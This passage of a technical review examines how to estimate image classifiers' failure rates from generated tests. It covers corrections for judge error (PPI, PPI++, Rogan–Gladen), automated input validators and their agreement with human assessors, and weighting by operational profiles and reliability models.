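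Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30, and those from PPI 0.35 to 0.44. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. An interval 0.96 wide always contained the true value, but it is nearly useless because it covers almost every possible value between 0 and 1. In several comparisons, the intervals around the uncorrected rate never contained the true value.

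The Rogan–Gladen correction is sometimes more precise than this. In their own experiments on Chatbot Arena, with a different judge and different chatbots, Lee and colleagues got 95% intervals with average widths of 0.18 to 0.27. But PPI++ is never less precise in large samples, so any reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen there must be something other than precision.

### Using one checked sample for several classifiers

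Human labels are expensive, so a tester who has used a checked sample to estimate q₁ and q₀ for one classifier may want to reuse those estimates for the next. The Rogan–Gladen correction might allow this. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the true failure rate changes, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same and the tester knows them accurately. The other methods do not have this property.

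Suppose the checked sample comes from an old classifier that fails on 8% of tests, and the tester wants the rate for a new one that fails on 2%. Sensitivity and specificity are 95% for both, so the reported rates are 12.2% for the old classifier and 6.8% for the new one. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 2.0% for the new classifier. PPI subtracts the old classifier's excess of 4.2 percentage points and gives 2.6%. PPI++, with the weight best for the old classifier, gives 4.7% because it relies more on the old human labels.

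The advantage disappears if q₁ or q₀ differs between the classifiers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J. An error of two percentage points in q₀ shifts a low failure rate by about two points when J = 0.9 and by about ten when J = 0.2. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help, because with a shared sample it is unbiased only when its weight λ is 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

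Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two others judged the answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at marking its answers. One judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's.

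With that judge and a shared checked sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points when it was actually ahead. The uncorrected scores also put it behind, but by only 13 points, so the correction more than doubled the error. The corrected estimate's 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true difference.

Using separate checked samples for the two models removed the confident mistake, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true difference.

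Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a sample, but failing to find one isn't enough to justify sharing. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The correction with a shared sample still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, depending on the judge, and both intervals for that gap excluded zero.

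### What carries over to generated tests

The formula applies to any procedure that sorts tests into failures and successes, whether a language model or an inherited label causes the false alarms. The assumptions about where the tests come from are harder to transfer, because the models in the studies above answered a fixed set of questions, and no search changed those questions to make the models fail.

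Some generated tests are close to this situation. If a tester rotates every image in a test set by ten degrees, every classifier is tested on the same images. People can then label a random sample of the images once, and the tester can score every classifier against those labels without assuming that q₁ and q₀ are the same for all of them. That assumption would be doubtful even here, because some classifiers may be more likely than others to repeat the mistakes in the expected labels.

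A search produces different images for each classifier, so the tester cannot reuse the labels. Reusing q₁ and q₀ is also risky. The specificity depends on how often the search changes an image's true class and the classifier outputs the new class, and label preservation varied widely between generators in Riccio and Tonella's crowd study. The specificity probably also varies with the classifier, since a search has to alter an image more to change a robust classifier's output. It is safest to check a separate sample for each combination of generator and classifier, and a new one when the search settings change. With separate samples, PPI++ is the better choice because the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen no longer applies.

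The tester also has to decide what counts as one test, because a search may try thousands of images from a single seed and keep one. If the tester records one final image per seed, including seeds where the search found no changed output, then p is the share of seeds with a reported failure and θ is the share of final images that the classifier gets wrong. People also have to check some of the final images from seeds without a reported failure. If the tester keeps only the reported failures, p is 100% and no correction can recover the total number of tests.

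Images from the same search are often related. If a generator makes ten images from each of 20 seeds, and one badly labelled seed spoils all ten of its images, the 200 tests provide much less information than 200 independent ones. Fiedler's analysis excludes dependent inputs and adaptive data collection, but a search usually involves both. The tester can partly correct for this by drawing random seeds to check, keeping all images from a seed together, and calculating the interval by repeatedly resampling whole seeds. This correction does not cover searches that combine images from several seeds.

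Error rates can also differ between kinds of input within one run. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, labels survived at very different rates for pizzas and teddy bears, so a single specificity for a run that mixes the two would be wrong for each. The average specificity can still give the right total for the same mixture of tests, but not for a run with a larger share of teddy bears.

Shen and colleagues handle such differences by dividing the tests into groups, estimating the failure rate in each and averaging the results, weighted by group size. They grouped language models' answers by the judge's confidence. A tester of image classifiers could group tests by the seed's class or by the size of the change. Dividing the tests leaves fewer human labels for each estimate, so they also restrict the judge's error rates in each group to a range that is plausible given the labelled answers.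 This introduces a slight bias but reduces random error. In their experiments, the combined method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method they tried, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

People may also find a generated image invalid or disagree about its class. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on the correct label or have a rule for settling disputes. They extend the correction to more than two outcomes by replacing q₁ and q₀ with a table of the probability of each report given each true outcome. A tester could use "classifier right", "classifier wrong" and "invalid" as the true outcomes. But a procedure that reports only "failure" or "success" gives a single rate, which is not enough to recover the shares of three outcomes. Direct labelling and PPI avoid this problem because the tester can estimate the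 share of all tests that are both valid and misclassified, counting invalid images as non-failures.

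## Whether a failure on an unrealistic input counts

A generated image can have a correct label and still look unlike anything a pen or camera would produce. A classifier that labels a speckled 5 as a 6 has made a mistake, because people can read the 5. Researchers disagree about how much such a mistake matters, mostly because they test classifiers for different purposes.

### Reasons for and against requiring realism

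Dunn and colleagues argue that a test image need not look realistic as long as people can recognise its class. They use tests to find out which features a classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace but switches to "castle" when clouds appear, it is relying on the sky, which is irrelevant to whether a building is a palace or a castle. They add that developers who want a classifier to classify images as people do should care about any image people can recognise.

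Riccio and Tonella do not require realism either, but they require validity because they consider quality assessments based on invalid images unreliable. They also note that cameras seldom produce the faint noise that some generators add, and conclude that those generators suit security testing better than ordinary testing. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, add that invalid tests use up the testing budget, so flaws that would appear on valid inputs can go unnoticed.

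Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that test inputs should be likely to occur in use, as well as realistic. They want testing to improve the reliability that users experience, which depends on how often each failure occurs. They cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Fixing those bugs would make almost no difference to users. Similarly, a photograph of a palace during a total eclipse is realistic, but such photographs are so rare that testing a classifier on them would do little for its users.

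Zhao and colleagues therefore want generators to search for inputs that are both common in use and likely to cause failures. Estimating how common a single image is would be very difficult, so they suggest estimating how common each group of similar images is and using naturalness as a substitute for frequency within each group. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

In security testing, an attacker chooses the input, so how natural or common the input is matters little. Zhao and colleagues leave attackers out of their plan because a probability distribution describes attackers' behaviour poorly. What an attacker can supply still depends on the system. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but someone who hands a cheque to a bank can change only what the scanner picks up.

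These positions are mostly compatible, since a speckled 5 can be irrelevant to a bank's error rate and still be useful to a forger. Researchers need to test the claim that a failure on an odd-looking image reveals which feature the classifier relies on.

### The eight planted faults

Dunn and colleagues tested this claim on the eight faults they had trained into classifiers. They created each fault using several hundred photographs whose labels followed an irrelevant feature, then checked on held-out photographs that the classifier did well where the feature matched the label and badly where it did not.

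The table shows how often the planted feature visibly changed in the direction that would reveal the fault. Each percentage comes from 100 generated tests.

| Planted rule | Tests starting from the first class | Tests starting from the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
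| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |

The average is 44%, and only six of the 16 percentages are above 50%. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the percentages may be low because the classifier learned some other feature that tends to accompany the planted one, or because the image generator is bad at drawing the change. For example, the search often removed leaves from around oranges but seldom added them to lemons, probably because the generator rarely draws lemons with leaves. So a tester who sees no pattern in the failures can't conclude that the classifier has no fault of this kind.

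The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Dunn and colleagues compare them with 0%, their figure for methods that make tiny pixel changes or add a fixed effect such as fog. A better comparison would be with results from the same search on a classifier without the planted fault. If the castles in the generator's training photographs had greyer skies than the palaces, making a palace look more like a castle would often add clouds, whatever the classifier relied on.

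EfficientNet-B4's failures showed no simple patterns for the same pairs of classes. This is some evidence against a general tendency of the generator, but Dunn and colleagues give no percentages for EfficientNet-B4. The best check would be to mix tests from faulty and ordinary classifiers and have people judge them without knowing which was which. A rate of 94% would almost certainly still stand out, but 9% might not.

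The experiment also starts from known faults. It shows that a real fault often leaves a visible pattern in generated tests, but a tester has to infer the fault from the pattern. To find out how often that inference is wrong, researchers would need to look for such patterns in tests of classifiers that lack the corresponding fault.

### Isolating the feature

The argument about the cloudy palace requires two images that differ only in the sky. Dunn and colleagues' search does not guarantee this, because it changes many values inside an image generator at once. A palace may gain clouds, a different roofline and rougher stone in the same test. If the roofline made the classifier switch to "castle", a developer who collects more photographs of cloudy palaces will not fix the fault.

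The cause of a failure may also be invisible to people. Generative models can leave faint artefacts in an image, and the search keeps any change that moves the classifier towards the wrong label, whether or not people can see it. If classifiers mainly use features that people have no concepts for, as Dunn and colleagues believe, the most noticeable difference between two images is a rather poor guide to what caused the classifier's response.

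An unrealistic seed also makes a failure harder to interpret. If the generator has smeared a palace's windows and columns, the building gives little evidence of its class, and the classifier may rely on the sky more than it would in a sharp photograph. If clouds then change the label to "castle", the failure shows that the sky has some influence, but not that clouds would change the label of an ordinary photograph.

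A tester can check the explanation by testing the changes separately. They can paste the original sky back into the altered image and see whether the output returns to "palace", or they can add only clouds to the seed. If clouds alone switch the label for many seeds, the classifier relies on the sky for images of this kind, even if the palaces look odd.

Artefacts and label changes also complicate another of Dunn and colleagues' results. The researchers took tests that EfficientNet-B4 had failed and gave them to two classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. These classifiers were right on 56% and 53% of tests made by changing pixels slightly, but on only 27% and 24% of tests made with the image generator. The researchers concluded that their tests reveal a different kind of fault. They are probably right, but almost any classifier will be marked wrong on an image that no longer shows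 its original class. If a fifth of the generator's images had changed class, that could explain up to 20 percentage points of the first classifier's 73% failure rate on them.

### Claims that hold without realism

An image does not have to be realistic to show that a classifier errs on some recognisable input. Security testers often need to show only this, provided that an attacker could submit the image.

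A failure on an unrealistic image can still partly support the claim that a classifier relies on a wrong feature. Changing only that feature in the image can show that it affects the output. Showing that it also affects the output for ordinary photographs requires either realistic test images or a reason to think that the classifier responds to both kinds of image in the same way.

Comparisons hold only for the kind of image tested. A classifier trained on speckled digits will probably beat one trained on clean digits in a test with speckle, but it may be no better at reading cheques. Similarly, if one generator finds 50 confirmed failures by adding speckle and another finds ten in ordinary-looking handwriting, the ten may be more useful to a bank.

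Unless a deployed classifier receives inputs like the generated ones, its failure rate on the generated inputs does not show how often it fails in deployment. Making every image realistic would not be enough, because the set could still be unrepresentative of the images the classifier receives.

### Validators that reconstruct the image

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have built validators, programs that accept or reject generated inputs automatically. DAIV and SelfOracle both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder produces an approximation of the image from that list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the VAE relies on regularities in its training images. It usually rebuilds an image well if it resembles its training images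 and badly if it doesn't.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, developed the method that Riccio and Tonella call DAIV. It works in three steps:

1. The decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value. The image's score is its probability under these predictions, so a good reconstruction gets a high score.
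2. The tester scores two sets of images, one of the kind the classifier handles and one of something else in the same format. For MNIST, the second set consists of small pictures of clothing.
3. The program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two sets. It then rejects any generated image that scores below the threshold.

DAIV measures separation with the F-measure, 2PR/(P + R). For identifying digits, precision P is the share of accepted images that are digits, and recall R is the share of digits that the validator accepts. The F-measure is high only if both are high. For MNIST it was 0.99, and the validator rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing images.

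SelfOracle, originally designed for self-driving cars, doesn't need a second set of images. It measures the error between each training image and its reconstruction, then fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to those errors. The tester chooses what share of ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject, and the curve gives the corresponding error threshold. Riccio and Tonella allowed 0.01%.

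### How well the validators agree with people

Riccio and Tonella gave both validators the images that their crowd workers had judged. The validators agreed with the workers 78% of the time, averaged over both validators and the three datasets, which the researchers call a good match. However, the workers had accepted most of the images, so a validator could score well by accepting everything. The table includes such a validator and adds up the published counts for the 914 images on which the two assessors agreed.

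| | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 90% | 70% | 81% |
| Invalid images rejected, out of 95 | 0 | 40 | 29 |
| Valid images rejected, out of 819 | 0 | 216 | 107 |
| Valid share of the accepted images | 90% | 92% | 92% |

Both validators agreed with people less often than a rule that accepts every image would. They raised the share of valid images by only about two percentage points, and DAIV discarded more than a quarter of the valid images to do so. The 78% is therefore not evidence that these two validators work well, though a validator might be more useful with other generators, which produce more invalid images.

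Agreement can mislead in the same way outside image testing. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers of sentence pairs in a benchmark. On one collection, the models' agreement with the majority of human judges was 0.937 to 0.953, slightly above that of a panel of five people. But none of the models was better than a single human judge at finding faulty items.

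The validators' errors on images show that they measure resemblance to the training data rather than readability. DeepJanus turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines, and people could read 46 of the 76 images on which they agreed. DAIV rejected all 76 and SelfOracle rejected 75, including all 46 readable ones, because nothing in the training photographs looked like them. SelfOracle caught no invalid images outside this batch, so its 29 correct rejections do not show that it can distinguish readable from unreadable images.

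The opposite error occurred on ImageNet. Sinvad produced some images that people saw as incoherent patchworks with no real object in them, and both validators accepted all of them. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet's photographs contain so many edges, colours and textures that the VAE learns to rebuild almost any picture from these features. In addition, DAIV's second set of images, photographs of celebrities' faces, shared many of these features with ImageNet, so no threshold separated the two sets well.

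On the MNIST digits that DeepXplore altered, the validators' verdicts were nearly the opposite of people's. Both validators accepted all 18 images that people could not read. Of the 75 readable images, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. Riccio and Tonella note that DeepXplore's lighting effect made some images almost completely white or black. Such nearly uniform images are probably easier to rebuild than a clear digit on a faintly noisy background.

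Similarity to the training data also doesn't show whether the expected label is correct. If a generator turns a 5 into a perfect 6, the result closely resembles the training images, and a good validator should accept it, even though the expected label is still 5. Neither validator uses the expected label. Both accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers, although only 9% of the valid ones still showed the seed's digit.

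Filtering by similarity to the training data can remove the tests that a developer most needs. People use generators to produce inputs that the held-out test set lacks. A valid image that differs greatly from the training data is a good example, but it is also among the first that a VAE will reject.

### Invalid inputs and coverage scores

Dola and colleagues exclude unfamiliar images for a different reason. A classifier has learned from few examples like them, so its accuracy on the training distribution doesn't show that it will classify them correctly. In their study, an image is "valid" if it is close to that distribution, whether or not people can read it.

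They generated tests with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic for four MNIST and four SVHN classifiers. Their VAE rejected 42% of the tests on average and every test from DeepConcolic. The 42% does not measure how many images were unreadable. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three of the MNIST classifiers, but Riccio and Tonella's assessors could read every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed.

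The rate also depends on the model behind the validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, another generative model, which calculates the probability of an image directly. For the fourth MNIST classifier, the VAE rejected less than 1% of DLFuzz's tests, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Both validators distinguished digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99, so doing well on that easy comparison did not determine how they would treat a digit with faint noise.

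Unfamiliar inputs can also distort measures of how thorough a test set is. In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. The equivalent for classifiers is neuron coverage, the share of the network's internal units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes the underlying assumption that tests exercising more of a classifier's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors.

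For one small MNIST classifier, the DeepXplore tests accepted by the VAE activated 20 of the 52 units (38.5%). Adding the rejected tests raised coverage to 29 units (55.8%). A conventional program usually handles invalid input in separate code, but a classifier processes every image with the same units. An unrealistic image can activate units that ordinary images do not, so a generator designed to increase coverage may tend to produce unrealistic images.

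Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of accepted and rejected tests on four measures, for every combination of tool and classifier. The rejected tests had at least as much coverage in 72% of the comparisons. A third of all comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so the rejected tests' coverage was automatically at least as high. Without that tool, the share is just under 60%. This still suggests that people cannot tell from a high coverage score whether a test set consists of familiar images.

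The researchers then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search objective, so that it looked for images that were both misclassified and similar to the VAE's training data. This produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which tests to accept, so the increase shows that the search can find images that score well enough to be accepted. People would have to check whether the images were any more readable.

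Dola and colleagues also suggest placing a validator in front of the deployed classifier, so that the system returns an error for unfamiliar inputs. Testers would then run the classifier only on inputs the validator accepts, and test the validator on a wider range. A failure on a speckled 5 would not count if the validator always blocked speckled images. The bank might still have a problem, because customers whose cheques went through a slightly noisy scanner would get errors for digits anyone can read.

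### Asking people about the uncertain cases

Ghobari and colleagues built a validator, HiL-TV, that combines automatic checks with human judgement. It compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, such as the average pixel difference, the similarity of textures and a VAE's reconstruction error. A simple classifier, trained on image pairs that people have judged, uses these measures to predict whether a new pair is valid. HiL-TV accepts a prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. When none of the remaining predictions meets this condition, a person judges a few of the uncertain pairs, and HiL-TV retrains the classifier and tries again.

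The researchers tested it on photographs from a company that inspects power lines for faults. The company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 South Korean photographs, partly to imitate Canadian weather. Some of the edited images were useless, including one in which a white-out hid the equipment. Two trained labellers looked for distortions, missing parts and invented objects. Company experts then checked that any defect, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and that no new one had appeared. To count as valid, an image had to be fairly realistic and readable and keep its original label, whereas a VAE checks only whether an image resembles its training data.

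HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy on these photographs after people had judged 19.5% of them. On a second dataset, of altered CIFAR-10 images that people had sorted into "car" and "not car", people had to judge 48.8% for it to reach the same accuracy. Both accuracy figures count the human judgements as correct. On the images the program decided by itself, it was wrong about 5% of the time for the power lines and 8% for CIFAR-10. Accepting every image as valid would have produced more errors, since only 54% of the power-line images and 81% of the CIFAR-10 pairs were valid.

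In a separate comparison with the same number of human labels, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy over the two datasets. Using all 13 measures instead of only the VAE's reconstruction error raised average accuracy by 15.0%, and asking people about uncertain cases added another 7.5%.

Real use would probably be harder. The researchers simulated human judgements by looking up recorded labels, and they had already removed the 13% of power-line images on which the labellers disagreed, which are the ones people would be most likely to judge inconsistently. The classifier also learns what counts as valid from one set of alterations, so a tester who switches to another generator should have people judge a new sample.

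### Validators built on newer image models

Testers can use image models that also learn from text to check what a picture shows, not only how familiar it looks. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned images and scores how well a piece of text fits an image. A tester can use it to score each class name against a generated image, then compare the best-fitting name with the expected label.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses CLIP in this way as a substitute for human recognition. The researchers altered images while keeping a classifier's output the same. At the largest alterations, the classifier still gave every image its original label, while CLIP did so for only 24% of the CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the ImageNet ones. Guessing would have matched the original label 10% of the time. On ImageNet, CLIP still recognised 61% of images with random noise of the same strength, so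 the amount of noise alone does not explain the drop. A VAE could not be used for this comparison because it does not assign labels to images.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes, however, that CLIP is poor at telling apart similar classes, such as models of car or species of flower, and that it represents the kind of object more than any damage to it. Its representations of scratched and clean parts can be almost the same, so it would be a risky way to check whether a crack in an insulator is still visible after snow is added to the image.

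CLIP can also miss mistakes that make an image unrealistic. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP's scores with people's ratings of how well generated pictures matched their prompts. When a prompt asked for two knights fighting on horseback and the picture contained only one, people marked it down, but CLIP's score did not seem to reflect the mistake. Combining CLIP's scores with human ratings of visible defects brought them closer to people's judgements, which suggests that the scores alone had missed much of the information about defects.

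Some developers of recent generators still rely on people. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool in which a language model rewrites the description of a photograph and a diffusion model draws the new version. Its developers hired crowd workers to validate the images. Maryam and colleagues also chose human assessors, expecting people to judge more accurately whether an image belongs to the task.

A tester who does use a model as a validator should measure its two kinds of error separately. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of image editing, used vision-language models to check that a small addition to an edited image had not affected the quality of the edit. The study ran each model on 780 sham images to measure how often the model objected without cause, and on deliberately degraded images, some blurred, to measure how often it missed a real problem. The two models it relied on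 differed in what they could detect, and for one property, requiring both to approve an image added little. For generated tests, the equivalent would be to run the validator on unaltered seeds and on images from the same generator that people have already rejected.

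## From a count of failures to a failure rate in deployment

Even a validator that made no mistakes could leave a tester with an unrepresentative test set. It judges images one at a time, while the failure rate in deployment also depends on how often each kind of image occurs. Let pₖ be the probability that an input in use is of kind k, and λₖ the share of inputs of that kind that the classifier gets wrong. The deployment failure rate R is the sum over all kinds:

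R = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + …

The probabilities pₖ make up the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that a list of everything that might occur is not a profile, because it doesn't include how often each thing occurs.

### One classifier, two mixtures

Suppose a program reads the digits on a bank's cheques, and the digits come in three kinds.

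| Kind of digit | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 90% | 1% | 0.900 points |
| Faint ink | 9.9% | 5% | 0.495 points |
| Stamp over part of the digit | 0.1% | 80% | 0.080 points |

The program misreads 1.475% of digits in use. A tester who collects 100 images of each kind will see about 86 failures in 300 tests, or 28.7%. All 300 images could be genuine scans with correct labels, so checking each one for realism would not reveal that 28.7% overstates the failure rate in use.

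The mixture also affects which failures look important. Stamped digits cause 93% of the failures in the equal set but only about 5% of those in deployment. If developers fixed every failure on stamped digits, the failure rate in the equal set would fall from 28.7% to 2%, but the deployment rate would fall only to 1.395%. Halving the errors on clean scans would cut the deployment rate further, to 1.025%, while hardly changing the rate in the equal set.

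Even with ordinary inputs, measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs tested. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

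### Importance weighting

Importance weighting applies this idea to any test set with known sampling probabilities. If the test procedure produces kind k with probability gₖ, each test of that kind gets the weight pₖ/gₖ. In the equal set, gₖ is one third for every kind, so the weights are 2.7 for clean scans, 0.297 for faint digits and 0.003 for stamped ones. The expected 1, 5 and 80 failures then give

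(1 × 2.7 + 5 × 0.297 + 80 × 0.003) / 300 = 1.475%.

This estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in a single test run. It depends mostly on the 100 clean scans. The classifier has a 37% chance of getting all of them right, and the estimate then drops to about 0.6%. Its standard error is 0.92 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for 300 digits drawn at random from real cheques.

Unequal sampling works better when testers can guess which inputs are likely to fail and how much those inputs matter in use. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate the share of views that went to posts breaking a given policy. The system is more likely to draw posts with more views and higher risk scores. A language model labels the posts, and the system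 divides each result by the post's probability of being drawn. With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone.

In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few posts with extreme weights dominated each estimate.

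Weights correct the proportions between kinds of input, but not the selection of inputs within a kind. Wiesbrock therefore recommends dividing the inputs until the failure rate is probably the same for all samples from one kind, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically. The problem is worse when the inputs come from a search for failures. If the search pushes clean scans towards the border between 5 and 6, the classifier might get 60% of them wrong instead of 1%, and a weight of 2.7 would then multiply the wrong failure rate.

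### Why the weights are hard to get for generated tests

Pinterest's system sets the probability of every draw in advance, so that probability is known. To calculate it for an image from an adaptive search, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every seed and every sequence of random changes and classifier outputs that could have led to the image, which nobody can do in practice.

Testers can sample adaptively and still estimate the failure rate in operation. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares selection methods meant to both find many failures and provide this estimate. Some, such as DeepEST, adapt as testing goes on. But they select from a fixed set of operational inputs, whereas a generator makes new ones.

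Even if testers draw the seeds at random from real use, the share of seeds with a reported failure still depends on the search budget, so it is not the failure rate in deployment.

Generators also leave out parts of the distribution, and reweighting can't make up for a kind of input that has no tests. Suppose a generator never draws faint digits. Clean and stamped digits contribute 0.98 percentage points to the deployment rate, and faint ones could add anything from 0 to 9.9 points. The tester knows only that the rate is between 0.98% and 10.88%. Gaps like this are likely in practice. For example, Dunn and colleagues' generator seldom put leaves around lemons, and truncation is meant to produce more typical images and fewer unusual ones.

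Dobi and colleagues avoid gaps by adding a small constant to each post's risk score, so even the least suspicious post could be selected. They can do this because Pinterest's logs list every post that anyone viewed that day. A tester has no such list of the inputs a generator fails to produce.

The profile is uncertain too. In their plan for finding failures that are common in use, Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class and that the profile can change after deployment. If stamped digits rose from 0.1% to 2% of use and clean scans fell by the same amount, the cheque reader's failure rate would double to about 3%, even if the program stayed the same.

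Usage logs are a good source for the profile because testers only need to know the kind of each input, not its correct label. But a log can easily miss rare kinds. A random log of 500 cheque digits has a 61% chance of containing no stamped ones, so their absence wouldn't show that stamped digits never occur.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles this uncertainty with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. If mₖ of M logged inputs are of kind k, the expected probability of that kind lies between mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. With s = 2 and no stamped digits among 500 logged inputs, the range is 0% to 0.4%. At a failure rate of 80%, stamped digits could raise the deployment failure rate by up to 0.32 percentage points, four times their actual contribution.

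A larger log does not help if it is incomplete in a systematic way, for example because privacy rules exclude some users.

### Zhao and colleagues' reliability model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, present a model that replaces kinds of input with small cells of the input space. Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which the inputs are points in a square and the classifier sorts them into two classes. The model works in five steps:

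1. It finds the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, which is 0.004013 of the square's side. It then divides the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004, on the assumption that all points in such a small cell have the same correct label.
2. It estimates the probability of each cell by placing a smooth bump over every data point and adding up the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation.
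3. It gives each cell a correct label.
4. It runs the classifier on random points in the cell and counts how many outputs differ from that label. This share is the cell's local failure rate.
5. It multiplies each cell's probability by its local failure rate and adds up the results. It also calculates an upper bound from the uncertainty in both estimates.

A cell that contains labelled data points takes their label. If the points have conflicting labels, the model sets the cell's failure rate to 100% as a precaution. If the cell is empty, the classifier under test labels random points in it, and the majority label is treated as correct.

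Using the classifier's own predictions to judge it hides errors. If it gets every point in an empty cell wrong, the vote adopts the wrong label and the cell's failure rate is 0%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest having people label regions where the classifier does very badly, but the tester would have to find those regions first.

The table gives their results. The third column treats all tested cells as equally likely, and the last weights them by the estimated profile.

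| Data | Test-set error | Unweighted average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raises the estimate for the Siemens points because most errors occur near the border between the classes, where the data are dense. On MNIST, it cuts the estimate by about two-thirds, so the failures must be concentrated in less probable cells.

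The weighted estimates are hard to reconcile with the test-set errors. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data are a random sample of use, in which case the test-set error is an unbiased estimate of the deployment rate. Yet the model's estimate is about a quarter of the test-set error for the Siemens points, and about a tenth for the sparse artificial points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifiers' robustness. The labels of the empty cells probably also lower the estimates, since they hide any consistent error. The model's 97.5% upper bound for the Siemens points is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, because the model doesn't allow for wrong labels.

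The full space of images has far too many cells to test. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, and divided this smaller space into cells. They tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At their reported speeds, testing the cells one after another takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

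They measured each cell's failure rate by altering the pixels of images from it, assuming that all small alterations are equally likely. Real cameras and scanners produce some alterations more often than others, which may be why the estimates for images are higher than the test-set errors.

### Later reliability models

Dong, Huang and colleagues extend the model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They note that most empty cells will stay empty because few correspond to physically plausible images. For image data, they centre the regions on images from the data set, pick some of these regions at random and average their failure rates, weighted by estimated probability. This avoids voting on empty cells but leaves out any input far from the collected data.

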